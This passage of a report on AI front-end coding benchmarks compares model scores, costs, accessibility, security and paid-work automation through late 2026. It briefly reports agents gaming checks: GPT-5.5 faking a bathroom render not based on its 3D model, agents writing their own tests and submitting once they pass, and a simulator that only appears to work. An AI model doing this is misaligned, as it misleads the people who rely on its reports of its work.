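|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | 1519 | GLM-4.6, 1369 | 150 | 70% |
| 9 January 2026 | 1511 | GLM-4.7, 1444 | 67 | 60% |
| 12 February 2026 | 1567 | GLM-5, 1449 | 118 | 66% |
| 19 June 2026 | 1654 | GLM-5.2, 1593 | 61 | 59% |
| 29 November 2026 | 1822 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1683 | 139 | 69% |

(Qwen 4 Max had 1752 points in November, but Arena has listed earlier models in Alibaba's Max line as proprietary.)

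There was no gap between open-weight and proprietary models in July if Kimi K3 is counted as open-weight, like Moonshot's earlier models on the board. The size of the gap depends mostly on who released a model last. On LMArena's board, it fell from 150 points in December to less than half that a month later, because GLM-4.7 had arrived and Anthropic had released nothing new.

The lag is about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro joined the board on 23 October and had 1683 points in late November. Claude Opus 5, which joined on 27 July, had a similar score of 1691 in October.

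The gap between open-weight models and the leader has narrowed on Vibe Code Bench. In March 2026, GLM-5 scored 23.4% and the leader 61.8%. In December, under the stricter rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 71.5% and the leader 83.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is closer still to the leader, but it counts as open-weight only if it has an open licence like the older DeepSeek models on Arena's board. Open-weight models used to produce many apps that did not work at all, the kind of failure that lowers scores most on a test of functions.

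The gap may also be smaller for one-shot pages. Times of AI's *GLM 5.2 Surpasses Claude Fable 5, Tops DesignArena Rankings* reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on Design Arena's ranking of websites built without agentic tools. In the same month, GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 61 points on Code Arena. The two sites have different voters and requests, so the lack of tools may not explain the different results.

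### What an app costs

The cost of a given level of quality has collapsed, though the best available app has not become cheap.

| Model | Score, version 1.1.1 | Cost per app | Time per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 41 min |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 | 24 min |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 48 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.3% | $41.71 | 62 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 min |
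| Muse Ember | 64.0% | $0.05 | 3 min |

Claude Fable 5 joined Arena's board in June 2026, and the 1017 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash joined in October. Their test scores are practically equal, but the newer model costs about one seventieth as much. GPT-5.3-Codex led the benchmark in March with 61.8%, at $11.91 per app. Meta's Muse Ember now scores slightly higher under a stricter rule, at about five cents per app. The leading model, however, costs nearly twice as much as the leader did in March, even though Claude Fable 5.2 costs half as much as Claude Fable 5.

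Savings have come from lower token prices and from using fewer tokens. DeepSeek's model processes more tokens per app than Claude Fable 5.2 (44 million against 35 million), so it costs less only because its tokens are cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra needs less than half as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra for the same score, and its token prices are a fifth lower. Together these changes would reduce the cost to about $13. The remaining drop to $7.92 probably comes from a larger share of cheap tokens, such as input that the model has already processed. But in five of the nine series in the table of releases, the newest model costs more than the one before it, and Qwen 4 Max costs three and a half times as much as its predecessor.

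Claude Fable 5.2 scored nine points higher than DeepSeek's model but cost 38 times as much. Whether the extra points are worth the price depends on how much harm a failure would do and who would find it. Vals AI puts the cost of testing at about $2 per app, more than three times the cost of having DeepSeek's model build one. Even so, someone could have DeepSeek's model build the bill-splitting app eight times, test every version and keep the best one for less than the price of a single build by Claude Fable 5.2. That works only if the builds fail in different places and someone has first written down what to test.

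### Front-end skill and other skills

If front-end gains were just general coding gains, the same models should lead everywhere. Arena has a separate coding board on which people vote on chat answers to programming questions. Here are seven models that were on both boards in the week of 12–18 October 2026:

| Model | Coding board | Front-end board |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1562, 1st | 1678, 9th |
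| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1550, 5th (High) | 1813, 1st (Max) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 1545, 8th | 1755, 4th |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1542, 9th | 1786, 2nd |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1540, 10th | 1654, 14th |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 1539, 11th | 1629, 19th |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1524, 29th | 1672, 11th |

The models rank very differently on the two boards, and the gaps between their scores differ too. First and tenth place are 22 points apart on the coding board, which gives the first-place model a 53% chance of beating the tenth, and 139 points apart on the front-end board. The small gap on the coding board doesn't show that the models are almost equally good at general coding, because voters may be unable to tell a better answer from a worse one. They can try a web page, but few will run code from a chat answer. The coding board's margins of error are also as large as ±20 points, so the order within its top ten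 is mostly noise.

Arena's *Coding Index* is a better comparison because it measures agents on real coding work, using signals such as completed tasks, complaints and failed commands instead of votes between two outputs. Thirteen models appear both on the index of 22 November and among the front-end scores of 29 November. Their order is almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and no model moving by more than two places, so the current models that are better at building front ends are also better coding agents. The true relationship may be weaker, because some of the coding sessions surely involved websites and both rankings rely on Arena's users.

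The most interesting exception is Kimi K3, which led the front-end board in July but scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, according to The Decoder. Some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%. On Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, which ranks agents on building phone apps, Kimi K3 scored 12.0 and Claude Fable 5 scored 22.7, though their error ranges overlap. A company can evidently lead in building web pages without leading in mathematics, and perhaps without leading in related kinds of programming.

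Conversely, two models can tie on server code and differ on front ends. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran agents on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework used mainly for the server side of web applications. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Claude Fable 5.1 was 53 points ahead on the October front-end board and 8 points ahead on Vibe Code Bench. Because both models succeeded in 92% of the Rails runs, that test had little room to separate them, so the comparison is only weak evidence that their front-end skills differ more than their server-side skills.

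### Why the models improved

AI companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so the best evidence on causes comes from a small open one. Yang and colleagues trained UI2Code^N, a model with 9 billion parameters, to rebuild pages from screenshots, and measured it on Design2Code after every stage:

| Stage | Score | Share of the remaining shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.0% | |
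| Further pre-training on pairs of page images and code | 53.3% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 79.3% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning on rendered pages | 88.6% | 45% |

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever model behavior earns a reward, added the fewest points. But it came last, when there was least left to gain, and it removed nearly as large a share of the remaining shortfall as the other stages did.

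The reward was based on how the pages looked. For each target picture, the model wrote a batch of versions, and software rendered them. A judge model compared the versions in pairs, and each version earned a point for every win and half a point for every tie. A page that failed to render got −1. In experiments that started from the same fine-tuned model, this tournament worked better than scoring each page separately. Using CLIP similarity as the reward made the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning.

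Part of the gain could be spurious, as with any training against a judge, and some of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, whose model supplied part of the reward. Two checks suggest that the gain is real. Human raters scored the model's page edits 4.60 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 4.87 after. The model also did not start pinning every element to fixed coordinates, which can help match a screenshot but makes code brittle.

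A second plausible cause is that agents look at the pages they build. The evidence for this is again stronger than the correlation between browser use and scores on Vibe Code Bench. Yang and colleagues had the same model revise each page repeatedly after seeing it rendered. On real pages, its score rose from 66 on the first attempt to 74 on the fifth. On simpler synthetic pages, it rose from 92 to 97 on the second attempt and then stopped rising. The finished model scores 76.5 on the real pages elsewhere in the paper, so this test may have used an earlier version. Only the number of attempts changed, so the gain must come from the revisions.

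Inspecting its own page helps a model only if it can see what is wrong. In the test of flawed pages, GPT-4o improved the real pages 26% of the time and GPT-5 did so 85% of the time. If the debts overlapped the expense form in a bill-splitting app, a model with GPT-4o's vision could inspect the page and leave it no better. Better vision makes self-inspection more useful, so their effects are hard to separate. But vision can't be essential for everything, since Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on Vibe Code Bench without image input.

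These results all come from a small model copying static pages. They show that the methods can work, but not how much they contributed to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The figures for the large models are evidence against the idea that newer models do better only because they work longer. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 while using 40% fewer tokens and taking 17 minutes less.

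Some of the gains probably come from fewer setup and testing mistakes, not from better design or vision. Vals AI read the models' work logs and found that weaker models wasted much of their time on failed installations or never managed to connect the front end to the server. Others submitted an app without checking that it worked, even though they had plenty of time left. A model that stops making these mistakes will score far higher on Vibe Code Bench even if its pages look the same.

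## Testing later changes, accessibility, security and code quality

Nearly all the scores in the record since December 2024 come from apps that a model had just finished. But people keep changing an app after they start using it, and a first version can have faults that show up only when someone changes it, opens it with a screen reader or tries to break into it.

Suppose the bill-splitting app has recorded the dinner and the taxi, with balances of +50 euros for Ana, −10 for Ben and −40 for Chloe. Chloe then pays 60 Swiss francs for museum tickets, and Ana asks the model to "add francs". A correct change keeps the euro balances as they are and shows separately that Ana and Ben each owe Chloe 20 francs. A faulty change adds a currency menu to the form but doesn't update the calculation, so the app adds francs to euros and shows +30 for Ana, −30 for Ben and 0 for Chloe. The menu works and the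 balances still sum to zero, but the app no longer shows that Chloe owes 40 euros.

An evaluator therefore has to repeat the old checks after the change. The checks should include expenses saved before the change, since those have no currency attached and the new code may misread them. Ana's request was also vague. She may have wanted a single balance in euros, which would need an exchange rate. Web-Bench also tests successive changes, but it specifies each one explicitly.

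### Requests that build on earlier ones

*FronTalk* measures how much a model breaks along the way. It has 100 conversations of ten requests each, modelled on real websites, with 3,676 checks. A language model plays the user and fits the wording of each request to the current state of the site. The forgetting rate is

1 − (earlier checks that the final site passes) / (earlier checks that the site passed right after the request).

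If the bill-splitting app passed 30 checks over the first nine requests and the final version passes 24 of them, the forgetting rate is 20%.

With written requests, the rate ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The loss usually happened when two requests concerned the same part of a page and the model replaced the old feature instead of fitting in the new one. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77.5% of the checks when it got all ten requests in one message and 45.5% when they came one at a time, partly because it performed poorly in long conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with separate requests (75.0%) than with a single message (57.2%). A single-message test would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order for work where requests come one at a time.

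Several remedies reduced forgetting in GPT-4o:

| Addition to the normal conversation | Forgetting rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 56.0% |
| A repeat of all earlier requests | 6.3% | 62.3% |
| A browser agent's check of the newest request | 16.1% | 61.2% |
| A language model's check against all requests, without seeing the site | −0.8% | 58.8% |
| A browser agent's check against all requests | 0.4% | 65.3% |

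(A negative rate means the final site passes slightly more of the old checks than before.)

Repeating the earlier requests in the prompt removed most of the forgetting with almost no effort. Checking the running site against all of those requests worked even better, but the checks and the rewriting take more work.

Users can also sketch a change instead of describing it. In 608 cases, a model failed a check when given a sketch but passed it when given the equivalent text. The most common mistake was to copy a control from the sketch, such as a navigation arrow, without making it work.

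*EVOGENUI-BENCH* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 150 tasks of five requests each. A third of the tasks involve presenting information, a third involve interactive tools, and a third require the page to stay consistent with a simulated outside system, such as a film festival's schedule. The model returns the complete code after each request. A judge model then scores the page's presentation, its functions (including the earlier ones) and whether the tested model's description of its work is true. Each of the three must get at least 4 points.

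Claude Opus 4.7 came first, passing 74.9% of the requests but only 37.3% of the complete five-request sequences. GPT-5.5 followed with 61.7% and 21.3%. On tasks with an outside system, each model completed 20% of the sequences. Across all eight models, the pass rate fell to 39.4% on the third request and 35.1% on the fourth.

Peng and colleagues examined 110 cases in which a model passed one request and failed the next. In 58 of them, the model had broken something that used to work, and in the other 52 it had only failed to deliver the new feature.

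Some failed pages appeared to work. Claude Opus 4.7 built a drone simulator that displayed each new control setting but returned the same flight results for all of them. The equivalent in the bill-splitting app would be an exchange rate that changes on the screen without changing the debts. Screenshots alone rarely expose such failures. On a sample with equal numbers of passes and failures, the judge was right in 87.5% of cases when it had all the evidence, but in only 55.0%, barely better than chance, when it lacked the record of an agent's interaction with the page.

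### Vague requests and rounds of feedback

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from requests about as vague as Ana's. Each of the 50 tasks has a detailed specification that the coding agent never sees. The specifications yield 784 tests, which check whether features are present, how they behave and how the app handles errors. A browser agent runs the tests, and a language model turns the failures into feedback like a user's. The coding agent then revises the app, and the cycle repeats. The data is simulated, so the apps need no back end.

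These are some of the results, with harder tests counting for more:

| Model and harness | Tests passed in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Apps that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenHands | 56.6% | 82.1% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.6, OpenHands | 44.3% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 46% |
| GLM-5, OpenHands | 40.5% | 64.4% | 75.3% | 32% |
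| Seed 2.0 Pro, OpenHands | 26.9% | 44.7% | 53.7% | 14% |

Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 were 4 points apart in the first round and 11 points apart in the third, so a test of first versions would have missed most of the difference between them. However, because the pass rates are cumulative, they may not reflect features that a later round broke.

A better request helps, but it isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the full specification in Claude Code, both passed 68.1% of the tests in a single round. With the vague request, they scored 12 and 18 points lower in the first round, but by the third round both were about 20 points above the full-specification score.

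That comparison favors the vague request, because only the runs that began with it received feedback. The feedback also came from a tester who knew the hidden specification and tried everything in it. Ana would notice a missing franc balance but might never enter a negative amount in francs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test after eight rounds, so the tasks can be solved with a tester that thorough. GPT-5.4 acted as both the tester and the user. This raises a concern about bias because it also ranked first, although its verdicts matched those of human experts in 93% of 3,576 cases.

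A model could also ask what the user wants. *FronTalk* tested this with simulated users who answered questions but volunteered nothing, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 56.0% to 23.9%. When users only chose between options the model offered, the rate fell to 16.4%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions.

Some evidence suggests that newer releases keep earlier features better. In *FronTalk*, Qwen3-VL-30B lost 4.7% of the features it had built, about a tenth of the rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older model of similar size. None of the three benchmarks tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or their successors, so the gap between performance on single requests and on whole sequences may have shrunk since.

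### Repairs to existing projects

SWE-bench Multimodal uses problems that users reported in real software projects. Each report includes a screenshot, plot or diagram, and the model has to find the cause in the project's code and fix it. The benchmark has 517 problems, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multimodal*.

Anthropic published these scores in July 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5:

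| Model | SWE-bench Multimodal | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.4% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 54.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.4% | 89.5% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 21 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the visual problems but only 5 points higher on the multilingual ones, which are ordinary repairs in nine programming languages. The visual problems left far more room for improvement. Claude Opus 5 also beat Claude Fable 5 here, but Claude Fable 5 did better at building new apps on Vibe Code Bench, so the model that is better at repairs is evidently not always better at building new apps.

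The models' developer produced these scores using its own harness, and LLM Reference ranks only Claude Opus 5 on this benchmark. The scores are a guide to progress within one company's models in mid-2026. Later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, may well score higher.

### What accessibility checkers can find

The usual standard for accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), now in version 2.2. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of the research, found that studies rely on it heavily. WCAG sets requirements called "success criteria" at three levels of strictness, and a page either meets or fails each one. For example, one criterion requires that people can operate everything from the keyboard, and another that every control has a name and a role that a screen reader can announce.

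The criterion for contrast is a calculation. It takes the luminance L of the text and of the background, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and requires for ordinary text that

(L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05) ≥ 4.5.

Suppose the bill-splitting app shows settled debts in a light grey with a luminance of 0.32 on a white background. The contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.37, or about 2.8, so the text fails.

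A program can do this calculation for every piece of text on a page, and can also find form fields without labels. It has more trouble judging meaning. If the amount field's label reads "Field 2", a checker may pass it, though a blind user wouldn't know what to enter. *AccessGuru* (2025) divides violations into syntactic, semantic and layout problems. It measures syntactic and layout corrections by their compliance with the rules, but judges semantic corrections by comparing them with those of human experts. A checker also tests only the current state of the page, so if the expense form appears after a click, a person or a script has to open it before the checker can test it.

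### How accessible model-written sites are

Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) covered hidden states in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* by using a script to move through each site and run three checkers along the way. Coding agents built 90 sites for three projects: a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The requests did not ask for accessibility.

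All 90 sites had accessibility violations, including text with too little contrast, and they averaged 80 faulty elements each. In the meal planner, the project closest to the bill-splitting app, 27 of 30 sites had form fields without reliable names. Yet 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test, so they would have scored full marks on a workflow test.

Huq and colleagues also calculated an accessibility score, which averaged 88 out of 100. The formula is 100 × (1 − (a + b)/2), where a is the share of elements with a violation and b is the share of the tested criteria that the site violates. The score is easy to misread because it doesn't reflect how serious each violation is. A bill-splitting app that had violations in 20% of its elements and violated 10% of the criteria would score 85, even if one of those violations made the "Add expense" button unreachable from the keyboard.

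Three blind testers tried one site from each project. On the meal planner, where the checkers had found 15 faulty elements, each tester reported five to ten problems. On the travel site, where the checkers had found 25, each reported only two or three. A count of violations is therefore a poor guide to how hard a site is for a particular person to use. Low contrast, for instance, makes no difference to someone who uses a screen reader but matters to people with poor sight.

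Human-made sites do not set a high standard for accessibility. According to *AccessGuru*, the vast majority of web pages fail the guidelines, and Huq and colleagues cite earlier research in which model-written code was slightly more accessible than human code. But that research mostly covered code snippets and static pages, and no human developers built the same three sites for comparison.

The study tested only one release from each model family, so whether newer releases do better is unclear. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score (92.9) and GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest (84.8) when all four models ran at high effort. Changing the effort setting made no significant difference. The agents had the relevant knowledge, since nearly half of the readable records of their reasoning mention accessibility, but none of them ran an accessibility check.

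Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the builds with "Skills", files of instructions that an agent can consult. One Skill covered accessibility in general, and the other covered contrast and included programs for checking it.

| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Share of elements with poor contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
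| Tests of functions passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

Both Skills improved accessibility, but no site became fully accessible. The general Skill also seriously damaged the sites' functions, most of all in the meal planner, where the pass rate fell from 93% to 63%. Some repairs created new barriers. Agents gave buttons longer hidden names that no longer contained the visible words, which can stop voice-control users from activating them.

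The narrow Skill had the better trade-off. It improved the overall score as much as the general one and lowered the function score by only 3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. An agent can run a contrast program to see whether a colour passes, whereas an agent advised to make a site accessible has to decide what to check. With the general Skill, agents ran an accessibility check in only 11 of 24 builds.

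Repairing finished sites has a similar drawback. In *WebAccessVL* (2026), GPT-5 reduced the average number of violations per site from 5.3 to 1.7, but it rebuilt the sites from scratch and so did not preserve their design. (Its method of counting differs from that of Huq and colleagues, so the totals are not comparable.)

### Records that a stranger can read

Some of the worst security faults are not visible on the page. Suppose the bill-splitting app keeps its expenses in an online database that the browser contacts directly. The database needs a rule such as "a user may read an expense if they belong to its group", but a model might write "any logged-in user may read expenses". Ana would notice nothing, because the page requests only her own group's records. But Dana, who has an account and belongs to another group, could send her own request from the browser and read what everyone has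 spent.

To test for this, an evaluator logs in as Dana, requests Ana's records directly from the database, and checks that nothing comes back. Tests of ordinary workflows can only catch the opposite mistake, a rule so strict that it locks Ana out of her own records. Vibe Code Bench found many such lockouts but says it does not test security, so a model could raise its score by making the rules too loose.

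A second fault, cross-site scripting, is in the front end itself. If Ben types code as the description of an expense and the app inserts it into the page unchanged, Chloe's browser may run it. An app that passes every workflow with descriptions like "Dinner" may still have this fault.

### Code that works but is not secure

de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven model families through three releases each. The 32 models wrote 380,800 programs for 119 tasks. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another attacked it. The instructions never mentioned security. The share of programs that worked but failed the attack changed as follows in two of the families:

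| Family | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, about 30% | GPT-5, about 10% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 31% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 24% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 28% |

In every family, the newest release wrote more programs that worked and were secure than the first release did. Gemini's share of insecure programs hardly fell, because the newer model also got many more programs to work, and some of these were insecure.

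Progress varied by fault. OpenAI's main models eliminated cross-site scripting on these tasks, and those of Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax reduced it substantially. Qwen's models remained as vulnerable as before, and Moonshot's got worse. Some upgrades also brought back faults that the previous release had avoided. De Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat their security tests whenever they change models. Each task is a single function, so the results do not measure how often a whole app has the wrong access rules.

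*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, in three sizes from a single function to a whole project. The instructions again ask only for working code. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%. Because every task comes from a place where programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, these figures can't be generalized to all model-written code.

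De Moura and colleagues summarise other studies that also found security flaws in whole applications. In BaxBench, attacks succeeded against about half of the back ends that had passed their functional tests. In another study, at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4 had exploitable vulnerabilities.

The two 2026 studies did not mention security in their instructions, so they do not show how much directly asking for secure code would help. Letting the model work as an agent does not reliably make the code secure. *DualGauge* (2025) found that agents tended to write their own tests and submit the code once it passed, which does not help if the tests leave out the same risks the code fails to handle.

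Tools with safe defaults can improve security more than the intention to write secure code. One task in the study by de Moura and colleagues was to check a signed log-in token. In Go, 73% of the working programs were insecure because they accepted signing methods that they should have rejected. In Python the figure was 4%, because the usual library rejects a token unless the programmer names the signing method. For the bill-splitting app, a database that blocks all access until someone writes a rule would offer similar protection, but the model could still undo it by writing a bad rule.

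### Whether the next programmer can work with the code

When Ana asked for francs, the model could have copied the splitting rule and changed the copy. Both currencies would then show the right balances, and every user-side test would pass. But if Ben later reported that the app loses a cent when three people share 100 euros, a programmer might fix the euro copy without knowing about the franc copy, leaving the same error in francs.

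Evaluators can look for such problems by counting duplicated lines, asking a judge model whether an experienced programmer would accept the change, or requesting another change and seeing what breaks. SlopCodeBench, cited by Peng and colleagues, took the last approach and found that code can pass its tests at each stage while its structure steadily worsens.

Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench gives two scores for work on existing projects. The basic score counts solutions that work, and the "tasteful" score also requires good design in the opinion of a judge model. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported these results in July 2026:

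| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks but ranked last once design counted. Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on both scores, but the same share of each model's solutions passed on design, so the newer model had improved at solving tasks rather than at writing tidy code. These results depend on a judge model's assessments and a company's own benchmark, and the tasks are not specific to front ends.

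FrontierCode, by the AI company Cognition, also combines hidden tests with marks for code quality. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% on the benchmark's main set, up from 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 got its best score at medium effort. At the highest effort settings, it tended to rewrite code unrelated to the task, which the benchmark penalises even when the rewriting is good.

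A short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the lost marks, probably because "change nothing else" is easy to follow and check. The same instruction could protect the old euro balances when Ana asks for francs. It would be a bad instruction if the splitting rule were already duplicated in four places, because the programmer would then want the model to merge the copies before adding a currency.

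## What front-end gains imply for automated software work

People often take rising front-end scores as a sign that models will soon do most software work. The scores alone do not show this. The inference needs five further claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. For the bill-splitting app, they are:

1. An app with a high score works for Ana and her friends, and not only in the test.
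2. The requests in benchmarks resemble jobs that people pay for.
3. Writing the app is most of the job.
4. Companies will give a model the job once it can do it.
5. Progress on front ends will carry over to servers, databases and other software.

The latest scores largely support the claim that the apps work. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 83.5% of workflows on Vibe Code Bench, where a workflow passes only if every substep succeeds. But few benchmarks check whether an app works with a screen reader or whether strangers can read its data, so the scores show only that the apps work for the uses tested. The other four claims need evidence from outside front-end benchmarks.

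### Work that a paying client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid a professional to do. Most of the professionals came from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Each project consists of the client's brief, any accompanying files, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including web development, web design, video, 3D models, architecture and audio.

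Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but some work, especially design, met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

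In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. The table compares the rates of four models with their scores under Vibe Code Bench's old rule:

| Model | Vibe Code Bench, version 1.1 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | 4.2% |
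| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | 15.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so those that build better apps also complete more paid projects. With only four models, this could simply reflect general progress. The scores differ widely between the columns, mainly because most of the projects are not websites, and a model that builds good web apps may still make poor animations.

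Part of the rise since 2025 comes from more favourable test conditions. The newer models ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI at high reasoning effort, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result until it approved the work or the project reached its budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

Neither publication gives a separate rate for web projects. Some agents already produced acceptable code for interactive charts in 2025, and Mazeika and colleagues considered simple web visualisations well within the models' abilities. One of their projects requires a world map shaded by each country's happiness score and linked to a second chart, a task close to those in front-end benchmarks. However, they saw web games that worked but had amateurish graphics. They name web development among the fields where agents often could not check their own work and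 fix mistakes.

By 2026, the Center for AI Safety had listed coding among the kinds of work that models can do in minutes but that take people hours. The rate for web projects is therefore probably above 15.8%, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### Finding out what the client wants

Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out a large part of paid work, including back-end development, mobile apps, software testing and any job that requires talking to the client. Its prompt also tells agents not to ask questions.

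In autumn 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that in software development, graders usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of human professionals. Yet at about the same time, no agent completed more than 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The tasks in the two benchmarks differ in many ways, but models did best on GDPval when the prompt contained all the context, and less well in occupations that involve inferring what a client wants.

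Some newer models still struggle to work out what the user asked for. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has this weakness even though it solves extremely hard problems. Its high score on Vibe Code Bench doesn't reflect this, because the benchmark's specifications spell out the features. On Asuka-Bench, older models also did worse at first with vague requests than with full specifications.

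Public votes can miss the problem too. *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, a newsletter article from September 2026, praised GPT-6 Astra's designs but reported better results from Claude Fable 5.1 on complicated apps. GPT-6 Astra also tended to add text and controls that the task did not need. On Arena's front-end board in October, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 42 points with both at max effort, which corresponds to winning 56% of votes between the two. A voter who tries two bill-splitting apps for a minute may well prefer the one with extra charts and buttons, but someone who has paid for the app has to maintain them.

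### When it pays to let a model try first

A low success rate does not make a model useless to a client. Suppose the client lets a model try first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer only if the result is no good. If the model costs m, the check c and the freelancer h, and the model succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is

m + c + (1 − p)h.

Trying the model first saves money on average when its success rate p exceeds (m + c)/h, where m is the cost of the model's attempt, c is the cost of checking it, and h is the cost of hiring a person. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $22 per app on Vibe Code Bench, and the median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200. If the check costs $30 (an invented figure), the model's success rate must exceed 26%. If the model's attempt cost $150 instead, its success rate would have to exceed 90%.

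The formula assumes that the client notices every failure. Suppose that in 5% of cases the client misses a fault that later costs $2,000, perhaps because the bill-splitting app showed people the wrong debts for months. The model that costs $22 then needs a success rate of 71% instead of 26%.

Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with a similar calculation, which they call "autoflation". They work out how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if a model does every project it can complete for less than the freelancer's price. The calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work, so a real client would save less.

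The best reason to expect front-end work to be automated early is that the results are easy to check. Ana can see within a minute, without any training, whether the form works and the debts look right, while a fault in how the server handles two payments at once might take an expert days to find. Agents can check their own pages just as easily during development. ITBear, a Chinese technology news site, gives two more reasons: companies have a great deal of front-end code, and interface requirements are relatively clear.

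Checks get cheaper still if AI can do them, but AI judges make mistakes of their own. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens both the agent's work and the professional's, and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Automation rate according to people | According to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

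One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture that was not based on the 3D model. A judge can only notice this by inspecting the 3D file in the right program.

AI is better at checking websites than work made in 3D software, because a browser is easier to operate. The browser agent on Vibe Code Bench agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can create a website and then test whether all its features work. A company could therefore automate much of both building and checking a web page, which is harder to do for an architect's drawings. But the pages could still have faults that neither the building agent nor the checking agent looks for.

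### How much of the job is writing the page

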